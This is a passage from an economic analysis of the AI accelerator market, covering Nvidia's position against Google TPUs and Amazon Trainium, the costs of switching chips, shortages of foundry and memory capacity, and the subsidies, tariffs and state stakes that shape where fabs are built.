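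These shares are measured in H100 equivalents, the unit also used in *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. A chip's H100 equivalent is the number of 8-bit calculations it can do per second divided by the same figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The unit measures theoretical peak speed, so it ignores how quickly memory can supply data to the chip and how good its software is. Epoch's estimates could typically be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and those for Amazon are the least certain.

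Counting chips overstates Amazon's position relative to Nvidia's. Amazon had deployed 1.4 million of its Trainium2 accelerators by early 2026, nearly half the 3 million Blackwell GPUs that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) rates a Trainium2 at about two-thirds of an H100 and a typical Blackwell GPU at about two and a half H100s. Together, the Trainium2s therefore had only about an eighth of the Blackwell GPUs' computing power.

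Nvidia's share of revenue is larger than its share of computing power, because Nvidia adds a large markup and Google buys its TPUs mostly for its own use. Suppose that a unit of computing power costs $1 to make whichever company designed the chip, that Nvidia sells it for $4 (a gross margin of 75 percent, close to its actual one), and that Google pays $2 to Broadcom, which handles production of the TPU. Given the shipments above, Nvidia would have 75 percent of the two companies' combined computing power but 86 percent of the revenue.

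Amazon's chip revenue depends even more on how it is counted. In April 2026, Amazon (2026) put the annual revenue of its chip business, which includes ordinary processors, at more than $20 billion. It said the figure would be about $50 billion if the business sold its chips to AWS, Amazon's cloud division, and to other companies, as Nvidia does.

Computing power is the best of the three measures for judging who depends on Nvidia. Epoch AI finds that Google held more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, because of its TPUs. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, overlooked this when he wrote in a letter to shareholders (Amazon, 2026) that virtually all AI so far had run on Nvidia chips.

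### What a developer has to rewrite

CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, consists of compilers, debugging tools, libraries of ready-made routines and extensions to ordinary programming languages. Most AI developers rarely write CUDA code themselves. They describe a model in PyTorch, a free software framework, and PyTorch calls a small program called a kernel for each operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. On Nvidia's hardware, those kernels use CUDA.

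A developer who moves to another accelerator can keep most of the code that describes the model, but has to replace any kernels written by hand for extra speed, the code that passes data among thousands of chips, and parts of the software that serves the model to users. The developer also has to test the results, because chips can round numbers differently and a training run that is stable on one may fail on another.

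Compilers reduce the work of moving to a new chip by generating kernels for it automatically, but engineers can often write faster ones by hand. A company with a small computing bill may not mind if its programs run 15 percent slower. For a company that spends billions, the same slowdown would cost enough to pay for a large team of engineers.

Amazon (2026) claims that its TorchNeuron software lets developers run existing PyTorch code on Trainium "without rewriting a thing". This is a seller's claim, and it covers only whether the code runs, not how fast. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Speeds Data Center Builds, Boosts Trainium4 AI Chip Target* (2026) reports a customer's claim that training on Trainium3 gave it 3.5 times the performance per dollar. Such a ratio depends heavily on which chip the customer used before and how well engineers had tuned the code for that chip.

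AI coding tools should make it cheaper to port software to other chips. Amazon used AI agents to write two of its Trainium tools, according to Infobae's *Amazon venderá desde fines de 2027 sus chips de inteligencia artificial* (2026). One gives programmers precise control of the chip, and the other translates PyTorch code for it. These agents are well suited to writing kernels because tests can compare a new kernel's output with the old one's and measure its speed. But Amazon has described only work by its own engineers on its own chip, and has given no figure for what a customer saves. Nvidia can also use AI agents to speed up its software, so cheaper porting would not necessarily close the gap in performance.

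Jassy made a more general argument against lock-in on an earnings call reported in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026). He pointed out that people once expected Google's TensorFlow to be the dominant AI framework, but PyTorch has since become much bigger. This is good evidence that developers will abandon a leading framework, but weaker evidence that they will switch chips, because they could change frameworks and keep the same Nvidia GPUs. The rise of PyTorch may also have helped Nvidia's rivals by giving them one popular framework to support.

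### Chips that come as a system

Most Blackwell GPUs go into a rack called the NVL72, which holds 72 of them and 36 Nvidia CPUs. Nvidia's NVLink connections let the rack work on one model much as a single machine would. According to Epoch AI, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated the price of an early version at $3.2 million to $3.5 million. That is at least $44,000 per GPU, while Nvidia's chief executive had said a GPU alone would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Networking brought in 18 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in one quarter of 2025.

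A rival has to match the links between chips as well as the chips themselves. A buyer can't simply combine AMD's accelerators with Nvidia's connections. This ties buyers most strongly when they train one large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. The tie is weaker for inference, the running of finished models, because each copy of a model needs only a few chips or a few racks. A company can move its inference to another supplier one copy at a time and leave its training where it is.

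### A worked switching decision

Whether switching pays depends on how the savings compare with the cost of getting there:

net gain = (yearly hardware bill × saving × years of use) − porting cost − cost of delay

Amazon claims that Trainium2 offers about 30 percent better price-performance than comparable GPUs. If that is right, the same work costs 1/1.3 as much, or about 23 percent less. Suppose a buyer plans for three years and spends the first six months porting its software to Trainium2, which leaves two and a half years of savings. Suppose also that an engineer costs $500,000 a year, that the port takes 400 engineer-years at a large laboratory and 10 at a small firm, and that the delay costs each a tenth of its yearly hardware bill.

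| | Large laboratory | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly hardware bill | $10 billion | $10 million |
| Saving over 2.5 years | $5.75 billion | $5.75 million |
| Porting cost | $200 million | $5 million |
| Cost of delay | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Net gain | $4.55 billion | −$0.25 million |

The laboratory spends a thousand times as much on hardware as the small firm but only 40 times as much on porting, because a kernel its engineers write once can run on every chip in its fleet. If the ported programs ran 15 percent slower than expected, the saving would shrink to between 9 and 10 percent. The laboratory would still gain about $1.2 billion, but the small firm would lose about $3.6 million. A slowdown of 23 percent would eliminate the saving for both.

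If AI tools halved the cost of porting, the small firm would gain a net $2.25 million from moving, while the laboratory's gain would barely change. Cheaper porting therefore matters most to small buyers, who now have the least reason to move. A large laboratory can also benefit from being able to leave, even if it stays. If it used the threat of leaving to negotiate a discount of just 5 percent from Nvidia, it would save $500 million a year.

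A large laboratory can write the software it needs and switch suppliers on its own, but a small firm relies on free software that other people have tested, mostly on Nvidia's chips. The small firm would therefore prefer many others to switch first, which is close to lock-in as economists define it.

Researchers still mostly name Nvidia when they describe their hardware in published papers, according to Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey. Papers that mention AMD's accelerators rose from 251 in 2025 to 472 in 2026, but Apple's computers still got about twice as many mentions.

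Small firms can avoid porting software from Nvidia's chips by using AI models through a cloud service. More than 125,000 customers use Amazon's Bedrock, which runs other companies' models for a fee, and Amazon says most of this work runs on its Trainium chips. For that work, customers don't have to change any CUDA code because Amazon and the model makers have already done the porting.

### How reservations keep rivals out

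Limited manufacturing capacity can keep buyers with their current supplier even when they would gain by switching. Jassy told investors that all designers of advanced chips share one supplier, which gives each of them an allocation. Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, and the few companies that provide them commit much of their output well in advance. A rival that wins a large order can't fill it unless it has reserved enough chip production, memory and packaging, so a customer who needs accelerators quickly will go back to a supplier that has.

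Nvidia has reserved components and manufacturing capacity on a scale that no other chip designer is likely to match. Its purchase commitments for them rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Long-term contracts for memory account for most of the latest increase. Commitments for the fiscal year that begins in early 2027 rose from $87 billion in July, according to Nvidia's *Q2FY27 CFO Commentary* (2026), to $203 billion in October.

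In a shortage, a chip designer's market share depends partly on how much manufacturing capacity it reserved and how early. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites reports that Google could not secure enough capacity to meet its 2026 chip target. Because packaging was short, analysts cut their forecast of Google's output that year from four million chips to three million. If the missing million were all TPUv7s, they would amount to about 2.3 million H100 equivalents, more than three-quarters of what Nvidia shipped in the last quarter of 2025.

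It is harder to show that Nvidia reserves capacity to exclude anyone. Its customers want more chips than it can deliver, which is reason enough to order more parts. TSMC also reportedly refused requests from both Nvidia and Broadcom for extra capacity, so it decides who gets scarce wafers. It holds some back for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices, because it doubts that all the demand for AI chips will last.

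Reserving manufacturing capacity can still exclude rivals when nobody intends it to. In March 2026, Nvidia's sales of its H200 chip to China stalled, and it moved that chip's TSMC capacity to its newer Vera Rubin chips. Google's latest TPU uses the same 3-nanometer process as Vera Rubin. When an Nvidia product fails to sell, a competitor gets the freed capacity only if Nvidia has no other use for it.

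### Suppliers that finance their customers

Nvidia also helps some customers pay. It invests in companies that build AI models, and it supports smaller cloud companies that would struggle to borrow as cheaply as Google or Microsoft. In one arrangement described by Fortune (2026), Nvidia guarantees a minimum payment for part of a data center's capacity. If the rent exceeds the minimum, Nvidia gets a share of it. Nvidia had $32 billion of such agreements by October 2026.

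Nvidia's possible losses under its guarantees reached $118 billion, of which $105 billion is for a data-center campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI under 20-year leases. The investor Tomasz Tunguz estimated that Nvidia also owned $101 billion of shares in startups and cloud companies that buy its chips. That figure is his own tally, and the value of shares in private companies is uncertain. Tunguz (2026) also found that customers were taking an average of 60 days to pay after a sale, up from 45.

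Nvidia's financial support makes it harder for a rival to win an order on chip price alone, because the rival may have to match the financing too. AMD, which shipped about a thirteenth as much computing power as Nvidia in late 2025, could not easily guarantee a $100 billion campus. The support also makes Nvidia's market share harder to interpret, since some of its sales might not have happened without its own money.

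Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the risk was limited because other customers could use the systems if one changed its plans. That would probably be true if one AI company ran into trouble while demand stayed high. But if demand fell across the industry, the guarantees would come due just as the shares lost value and few others wanted the systems. Kress expected AI laboratories to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business in 2027.

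Suppliers' funding of AI developers has not so far stopped those developers from using rival chips. Nvidia (2025) announced a partnership under which OpenAI would deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, but OpenAI has since also committed to Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, the largest outside user of Trainium, but Anthropic agreed in 2025 to take a gigawatt of capacity on Nvidia systems.

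### The contracts for Google and Amazon chips

The strongest evidence against lock-in is the contracts that the largest AI developers have signed. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to buy another $100 billion of computing from AWS over eight years, according to Observer's *Why Andy Jassy Is Building AWS Faster Than Its Sales Are Growing* (2026). That averages $12.5 billion a year, compared with the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. AWS also rents out Nvidia GPUs, so the money may not all go to AWS's own Trainium chips.

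By April 2026, customers had committed to spend more than $225 billion on Amazon's Trainium chips alone. That is about half of what Nvidia's data-center business now earns in a year, but Amazon will receive it over several years. Infobae reports that Amazon's chip business still relies heavily on two customers, Anthropic and OpenAI, although Uber, Pinterest and Nasdaq have also signed up.

Anthropic has gone furthest in using several suppliers. At the end of 2025, Amazon had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at an Indiana campus that it reportedly built for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that Trainium2 made up about half of Anthropic's computing fleet by power use, and that Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs made up the rest. Broadcom plans to begin selling TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic (Epoch AI, 2026). A leading developer can therefore run on three kinds of chip at once, so its dependence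 on CUDA can't be very strong.

The mix of chips may also have saved Anthropic money. It reportedly spent 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet ended the year with about three-quarters as much data-center power. One explanation is cheaper chips; another is that Anthropic added much of its capacity late in the year and had paid for only a few months of it. The power figure for Anthropic comes from an OpenAI memo to its investors, and OpenAI had an incentive to portray a competitor as behind.

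By Epoch's figures, Trainium2 needs about 60 percent more power than Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system, for the same peak computing speed. A developer that can get plenty of power but has little money might still prefer Trainium2, while one with a fixed power supply might not.

### Does switching reduce dependence or move it?

A developer that moves from Nvidia to Amazon's Trainium or Google's TPUs gains bargaining power over Nvidia but still depends on TSMC and the same few memory makers. Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip business, named TSMC's capacity as one of his main obstacles.

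A developer that switches from Nvidia's GPUs to a cloud company's own chips may also become more dependent on that company. Many clouds rent out Nvidia GPUs, so customers can move programs written for CUDA from Amazon to Microsoft or Oracle, but those who have tuned their programs for Amazon's Trainium chips have so far been able to rent those chips only from AWS. Amazon and Google also make AI models that compete with those of the developers who rent their chips.

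Amazon intends to sell Trainium for use in other companies' data centers from late 2027, which would loosen that tie, but it has a reason to limit sales. Jassy explained that a sale brings in revenue at once, but a chip in Amazon's own cloud earns more over the five or six years it works there. As long as TSMC limits how many Trainium chips Amazon can get, selling them leaves Amazon with fewer to rent out.

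Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8 percent to between 71 and 72 percent at the start of 2027. It blames the cost of components and plans to raise prices in response. It would probably not do that if it feared losing many customers to rivals, though a shortage allows almost any seller to charge more. Sales to the largest cloud companies, some of which have their own chips, grew 71 percent in the year to October 2026, while sales to other data-center customers grew 195 percent. The difference could mean that the largest buyers are turning to their own designs, or it could reflect Nvidia's help in financing the others.

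In 2024, by Marciniak's account, European competition authorities raised similar concerns, identifying access to compute and cloud services, interoperability and switching costs as potential sources of lock-in and foreclosure (shutting rivals out of supplies or customers they need). Marciniak adds that a large cloud company can reserve scarce processors and offer developers free credits, then compete with those same developers. Identifying these risks does not establish that any company broke the law. To judge Nvidia's capacity reservations, an authority would have to distinguish orders Nvidia needs for its own customers from any it places to keep capacity from others. That is very hard while Nvidia can sell everything it makes, and would become easier if demand weakened and Nvidia kept paying for capacity it did not use.

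## What decides whether new chip capacity is built, and where?

Nvidia's reservations of manufacturing capacity would matter less if chipmakers could expand quickly, but a new fab takes two to four years to build. In 2024 and 2025, AI companies most often lacked electricity for their data centers. By May 2026, when CNAS published its report on the shortage, they were short of chips instead.

### What is scarce, and for how long?

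TSMC's 3-nanometer lines ran at about 70 percent of capacity in early 2025. Since late 2025 they have run near 100 percent and sometimes above it, partly because TSMC has put off maintenance. Customers have reportedly booked its 2-nanometer capacity through 2028. The shortage of advanced packaging, the main bottleneck in 2023, has eased somewhat.

Memory supply is just as tight. Each gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses wafers that could have made three to four gigabytes of ordinary DRAM. Some DRAM prices rose more than 600 percent in 2025, and analysts expected the shortage to shrink the PC market by 11 percent and the smartphone market by 13 percent in 2026.

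Much of the testimony about chip demand comes from executives with something to sell. AI companies often say that demand exceeds what they can serve, and chipmakers want customers to order early. Prices and profits are better evidence. CNAS found that renting an H100, a chip from 2023, cost more in 2026 than it had several years before, although older chips normally get cheaper. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that SK Hynix kept about 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026.

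Foundries expect the shortage to end sooner than memory makers do. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in April that supply would not meet demand until 2027. Samsung expects memory to stay short through 2028, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*, and Micron expects 2027 and 2028 to be much tighter than 2026. SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030.

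SK Hynix also says it has sold out of DRAM and HBM until 2029, according to The Standard's *SK Hynix unveils US$75 billion shareholder return plan after posting record profit* (2026). But its signed long-term contracts cover only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, so some of those sales must rest on weaker commitments. Investors also have doubts, and after the company announced record profits in October, its shares were still more than 50 percent below their mid-year peak.

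### Buyers are outspending their suppliers

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle planned to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, most of it in AI infrastructure. Asia's foundries and memory makers planned to invest about $136 billion, according to a March estimate that CNAS cites.

This ratio of five to one exaggerates the mismatch. The technology companies are spending on finished chips, buildings and power equipment, and will have to replace the chips within a few years. Chipmakers are spending on factories that can produce chips for much longer.

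How many chips the world can make in 2026 depends largely on what TSMC and the big memory makers invested in 2023 and 2024. They invested less in those years than in 2022, even though ChatGPT had set off the AI boom by then.

Chipmakers are now spending more. TSMC has set its 2026 budget at $60 billion to $64 billion. Zhang (2026), in *台积电法说会*, reports that the company has nearly 25 construction projects under way and that analysts' average forecast for its 2027 spending is $75 billion. SK Hynix is raising its investment from about 30 trillion won in 2025 to at least 40 trillion ($30 billion).

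SK Hynix also plans to return about 100 trillion won to its shareholders, two and a half times what it is investing, even though it forecasts four more years of shortage. Much of the money comes from a one-off gain on its stake in Kioxia, another memory maker. Spending more would not speed up the construction of a clean room, which takes years, but the company could have committed more of the money to later fabs.

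### Why chipmakers build less than buyers want

A chipmaker that builds too little loses some sales, but one that builds too much has to keep paying for a fab it cannot fill. Memory makers have repeatedly built too much. High prices lead them all to build at once, the new fabs open at about the same time, and prices collapse. CNAS counts more than 20 significant memory producers in the 1990s and three main ones today. The survivors were losing money on memory in 2023 and cut their investment, which is one reason memory is in short supply now.

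Orders can also be a poor guide to demand. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers canceled chip orders because they expected a slump. When car sales recovered, chipmakers had already given that capacity to other customers. To be sure of getting enough chips, many buyers then ordered more than they needed, and chipmakers that expanded to meet those orders ended up with idle capacity and large losses. Wei has said he is "also very nervous" about AI demand.

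A chip shortage can hurt buyers far more than it hurts suppliers. Carmakers had cars worth tens of thousands of dollars standing unfinished because they lacked chips that cost a few dollars each. The chipmaker loses only the price of the chip, so it has little reason to pay for spare capacity that would prevent carmakers' much larger loss.

The three large memory makers may have a motive besides caution, since each knows that a new fab would lower the price of everything its existing fabs produce. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is holding back out of caution or to keep prices high. TSMC, at least, does not seem to be protecting prices. Wei says the company does not want to leave business to others, and it plans to add another 3-nanometer fab in Taiwan, which should start volume production in early 2028.

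### A $20 billion bet

Suppose that a fab costs $20 billion. It returns $30 billion in today's money if AI demand lasts and $8 billion if it does not, and the chipmaker thinks the two outcomes are equally likely:

expected return = 0.5 × $30 billion + 0.5 × $8 billion = $19 billion

The chipmaker does not build, because it would lose $1 billion on average. Now suppose that a customer or a government promises to buy enough output to raise the bad outcome to $14 billion:

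expected return = 0.5 × $30 billion + 0.5 × $14 billion = $22 billion

The fab is now worth building. The guarantor pays $6 billion if demand fails and nothing if it lasts, so the promise has an expected cost of $3 billion. A smaller promise that raised the bad outcome to just over $10 billion would also get the fab built, at an expected cost of about $1 billion. Anything beyond that is extra profit for the chipmaker.

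The result depends heavily on how likely people think demand is to last. To justify building, the chipmaker needs to see about a 55 percent chance that demand will last, or about 38 percent if it has the $14 billion guarantee. A customer that thinks the chance is 80 percent would expect the same guarantee to cost it $1.2 billion. AI companies are usually more confident about AI demand than chipmakers are, so they should be willing to bear more of the risk.

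They are also the most likely to run out of money if demand collapses. If the guarantor goes bankrupt in the slump and pays nothing, the expected return falls back to $19 billion. A chipmaker that foresees this risk will want some of the money in advance.

### Who is sharing the risk now?

Memory makers have begun to ask customers for long-term commitments. SK Hynix has signed long-term contracts with 14 customers, usually for five years. The price follows the market within an agreed range, and customers put down deposits or give other security (Kwon, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*). A customer that has to pay a deposit is less likely to place duplicate orders for the same chips.

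Micron had 26 such agreements by the end of September, up from 16 in June, and some of them run through 2031. Customers have backed them with $32 billion in financial pledges, which is less than two months of Micron's revenue at its latest quarterly rate. The pledges would help Micron through a short slump but are too small to cover a long one. Samsung hopes to place 60 to 70 percent of its future capacity under contract.

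Nvidia has made the largest private purchase commitments, worth $390 billion. These commitments shift much of the risk from chipmakers to Nvidia, which depends on many of the same AI companies for its sales.

Governments share the risk of building a fab when they subsidize or finance it. Samsung and SK Hynix have each pledged 400 trillion won, about $300 billion, to build four fabs between them in southwestern South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *President defends state backing for chip industry against US tariff scheme* (2026). The state is offering tax breaks and help with power and water. Pledges this large stretch over many years, and companies can scale them back if the market weakens.

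The Office of the US Trade Representative objects to the Korean plan. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. takes aim at Korea's chip expansion* quotes its warning that oversupply "could arrive as soon as the new capacity comes online." South Korea disputes that it has excess capacity. The warning is consistent with the current shortage because fabs planned in 2026 will mostly open near the end of the decade. If every government adds capacity during the same shortage, together they could cause the next glut.

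### Where the new fabs are going

TSMC plans 13 advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six plants abroad. Taiwan offers engineers, suppliers and cheaper construction. According to a trade article cited by CNAS, building a fab in the United States costs about twice as much and takes about twice as long as in Taiwan.

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 was meant to close that gap. It provided $39 billion to support factories and a tax credit worth 25 percent of the investment, which Congress raised to 35 percent in 2025. The largest grants went to Intel, TSMC, Micron and Samsung. Intel later had to give the government shares in return for part of its money. TSMC's award was $6.6 billion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Taiwan Deal Pledges $500B to Expand US Chip Manufacturing*, or about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in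 Arizona.

The tax credit can be worth much more than a grant. Suppose a $20 billion fab in Taiwan consists of $15 billion of machinery, which costs about the same anywhere, and $5 billion of construction. If construction costs twice as much in the United States, the same fab would cost $25 billion. A 35 percent credit on the full amount would cut that to about $16 billion, which is less than the $20 billion cost in Taiwan before any Taiwanese tax breaks. The credit does not offset the higher cost of running the fab in the United States.

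TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, with a $12 billion budget and plans to start production in 2024. It later postponed the start to 2025, then began volume production in late 2024. The fab makes 4-nanometer chips, a generation or more behind the newest from Taiwan. Rick Cassidy, who then ran TSMC's American business, said in October 2024 that the fab's early yield was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. The figure is the company's own, for a process it already knew well, but it suggests that American workers can run a TSMC fab.

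TSMC has finished building its second Arizona fab and is installing the machinery. It has brought the start of production forward to the third quarter of 2027. By the spring of 2026 it planned six fabs there as part of a $165 billion investment, and customers had booked all the capacity of the fourth before its construction began.

Arizona still makes a small part of TSMC's chips. TSMC designed its first fab there for 20,000 wafers a month, about an eighth of its target for the 3-nanometer process alone. In 2025 Wei expected Arizona to have about 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometers and below once the company had built everything it planned there. Nearly all the rest would be in Taiwan, and Arizona's share could be smaller if TSMC keeps adding fabs at home.

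The overseas plants have not hurt TSMC much so far. Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ…AI需要は｢減速の兆しなし｣* (2026) reports that the company expects them to reduce its gross margin in the last quarter of 2026, but still forecasts a margin of 65 to 67 percent. As long as customers are paying shortage prices, TSMC can afford to build in more expensive locations.

### Which plants did subsidies cause?

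A company will accept a subsidy for a fab that it was going to build anyway. In the example above, a chipmaker that puts the odds of lasting demand at 60 percent expects a return of $21.2 billion and builds without help. Officials cannot see the company's estimate, so they are likely to subsidize some fabs that don't need the money.

The timing of TSMC's decisions in Arizona is a rough guide to whether subsidies caused them. TSMC chose Arizona two years before the CHIPS Act, so the act did not cause that decision, although the company said at the time that it was counting on government support. In April 2024, when officials announced a preliminary award to TSMC under the act, the company added a third fab to its plans. The grant and the tax credit probably mattered most at this stage, when TSMC had little evidence that it could make advanced chips profitably in Arizona.

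In March 2025 TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion without receiving a new grant. Either the Trump administration's tariff threats or American customers' demand for more chips could explain the decision. Customers had placed orders for the fourth fab, so TSMC would almost certainly have built it somewhere. For a fab like that, a subsidy or tariff affects where it is built more than how much capacity the world has. It may temporarily reduce total capacity if TSMC has to send scarce engineers to a place where building takes longer.

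Japan offered TSMC up to 476 billion yen for its first fab in Kumamoto, about 40 percent of the cost, and production began there in late 2024. The fab makes older kinds of chips, and two of its customers, Sony and Denso, own part of it. Japan is also funding Rapidus, a new company that hopes to start making 2-nanometer chips in 2027, which is a much harder task.

Europe's subsidies have achieved less. Germany promised about 5 billion euros, half the cost, for a fab that TSMC is building in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. It also offered Intel about 10 billion euros for a far more advanced fab in Magdeburg, but Intel lacked customers and dropped the plan in 2025. The European Union wants to make 20 percent of the world's chips by value in 2030. Its auditors said in 2025 that this was very unlikely, citing an official forecast of 11.7 percent.

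In Kumamoto and Dresden, companies that needed the chips invested in the fabs. Intel had a larger subsidy for Magdeburg than either of those projects had, but no customers investing alongside it. These are only three cases, and Intel also had financial trouble, but they suggest that a subsidy cannot easily replace customers.

### Tariffs and the agreement with Taiwan

The United States also uses tariffs to influence where companies build. Since January 15, 2026, it has charged 25 percent on some advanced chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the tariff covers a narrow set of imports not intended for use in the United States. It gives almost nobody a reason to build an American fab, because chips for American data centers are exempt, and so are most of the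 accelerators that Americans buy.

The administration has threatened a broader tariff ever since. Officials owed a review of the data-center exemption by July 1 but had not published one by late August (Stan, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*, 2026). In September, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies producing in the United States would not have to pay (The Korea Times, *Lutnick*, 2026). The government had not announced the broader tariff by November 26 (The Straits Times, *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US*).

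Taiwan negotiated its exemption from Section 232 duties in advance. Under a memorandum signed in January 2026, a Taiwanese company that is building a fab in the United States may import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity duty-free, according to a fact sheet from the U.S. Department of Commerce. Once the fab is finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. The duty on imports above the limit would be no more than 15 percent.

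For example, the owner of a fab designed for 20,000 wafers a month could import the chips from 50,000 wafers a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. The finished fab would make 20,000 itself, so the company could still supply the American market with 50,000 wafers' worth of chips a month without paying duty. To import more, it would have to pay the tariff or build another fab.

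The exemption has no value unless a tariff is in force. Even then, the tariff may not affect chipmakers directly. Taiwanese companies quoted in UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款* say they ship most of their chips to assembly plants, so their customers are usually the ones who have to consider the duty on the finished product. A fab also operates for much longer than any administration stays in office, and the next president could drop the tariff.

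In exchange, Taiwan agreed to $250 billion of investment in the United States by its companies and another $250 billion in credit guarantees from its government. The first figure includes the $100 billion that TSMC had promised in March 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *U.S. slashes Taiwan tariffs in new semiconductor trade deal*). Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chun, says that companies plan these investments themselves (UDN, *談美232關稅 鄭麗君：非半導體優惠已落實 半導體預先取得配額內免稅*). The government's support has started with $800 million of financing for companies that apply.

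After the agreement, TSMC raised its planned American investment by $100 billion, to $265 billion, and it is considering a site in Texas. Demand for AI chips grew quickly in the same months, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase the agreement caused.

In November the administration proposed a separate set of tariffs on 14 economies over what it calls excess manufacturing capacity. Its complaint against South Korea relies heavily on memory chips, yet the proposal exempts chips, servers and most chipmaking equipment, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here's what isn't*. The tariffs would fall on South Korea's other exports. The administration has until March 11, 2027, to announce a final decision.

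### What would outlast a fall in AI demand?

AI spending may not keep rising. The Bank of Korea estimated in October that South Korean exports could fall $100 billion short of earlier forecasts if American technology companies cut back. A slump would affect the various things these companies have paid for differently.

In a slump, accelerators would lose their value first. New chips would be cheap and plentiful, and a company with a fixed supply of electricity would get more computing from it by replacing its old chips. But the shortage has been keeping older accelerators in use for longer. Meta, for example, is extending the life of some older data centers because it cannot get enough new servers.

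A data center's connection to the power grid keeps its value longer than the accelerators inside. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Washington research institute CEPA, notes that companies wait years for a new connection. An owner that already has one can install the next generation of accelerators or sell the building to someone who will.

Fabs can outlast several generations of the chips they make. According to Zeng, TSMC and Samsung are only now reducing their capacity for 8-inch wafers, although the industry began moving to the larger 12-inch size around 2000. Fabs can also switch to different chips. Memory makers could move lines from HBM back to DRAM, and TSMC could sell more wafers to the phone makers that AI companies have been outbidding. Prices would then fall, which would hurt chipmakers but help people buying phones and PCs.

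The owner of a finished fab will normally keep it running as long as sales cover the running costs, because closing it would not recover the money spent on construction. The fab in the example, which cost $20 billion and returns $8 billion, is a bad investment, but closing it would be worse. The fabs with the highest running costs would be the first to close, just as the wartime smelters with expensive electricity had trouble finding buyers. If American and European fabs cost more to run than Taiwanese ones, a slump could move production back to Taiwan even after governments had paid to build elsewhere.

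If a fab stands idle, the engineers who know how to raise the yield of its particular process will take other jobs, and a new owner would need years to rebuild that knowledge. A government that paid for a fab to protect itself in an emergency might therefore have to pay again during a slump, by buying chips it does not yet need or covering part of the running costs.

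## How does it matter who owns the fabs and the data centers?

A government that pays for a fab, and may have to pay again in a slump, has good reason to ask for part of the company in return. The United States took such a stake in Intel in August 2025 and became its largest shareholder. The table compares that arrangement with four others.

| Arrangement | Who bears losses | Who appoints managers | Who chooses customers | How the state leaves |
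|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership (Micron) | Shareholders and lenders; the state can lose its subsidies | The company's board | The company | It stops paying subsidies |
| Passive state stake (Intel) | All shareholders, including the state | The board, which the state agrees to support | The company | It sells its shares |
| State share with a veto (Rapidus) | Whoever put in the money, often mainly the state | The board, within limits the state sets | The company, unless the state's veto covers the deal | It gives up the special share and sells any others |
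| State-directed fund (China's chip funds) | The fund, and so the state | The fund, where it has enough votes | The company, often under political guidance | The fund sells its holdings |
| Government-owned plant run by a contractor (most wartime aluminum smelters) | The government | The contractor, under its contract | The government | It sells or closes the plant |

The table covers only the formal rules, so it understates what officials can do under the first two arrangements. A government that sets tariffs, grants export licenses and hands out subsidies can influence a company even if it owns no share of it.

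### What the United States got from Intel

Intel had won up to $7.865 billion under the CHIPS Act to build fabs, and another $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the government. *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) explains that the construction money depended on milestones such as finishing a building or reaching a production target. Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration put the rest on hold to renegotiate.

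Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of August 22 gives the terms that followed:

- $5.695 billion, payable at once, for 274.6 million shares ($20.74 each)
- $3.175 billion, payable as Secure Enclave goes ahead, for 158.7 million shares held in escrow until then ($20.00 each)

The United States government received 433.3 million Intel shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, for $8.87 billion, which works out to $20.47 a share. President Trump said that the United States had paid nothing for the shares, while Intel called the deal an $8.9 billion investment. The government spent nothing beyond what it had already awarded, which supports Trump's claim, but it paid early and gave up the right to withhold money if Intel missed its milestones.

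If Intel's eligibility for Secure Enclave payments ends before all the money has arrived, the Commerce Department gets half of the shares left in escrow for free and Intel cancels the other half. For each of those shares, the department can therefore buy the whole share for $20 or get half of it for free. It would make more money by not paying whenever Intel's share price is below $40. However, the program's terms limit its freedom to withhold payment, and the armed forces want the chips.

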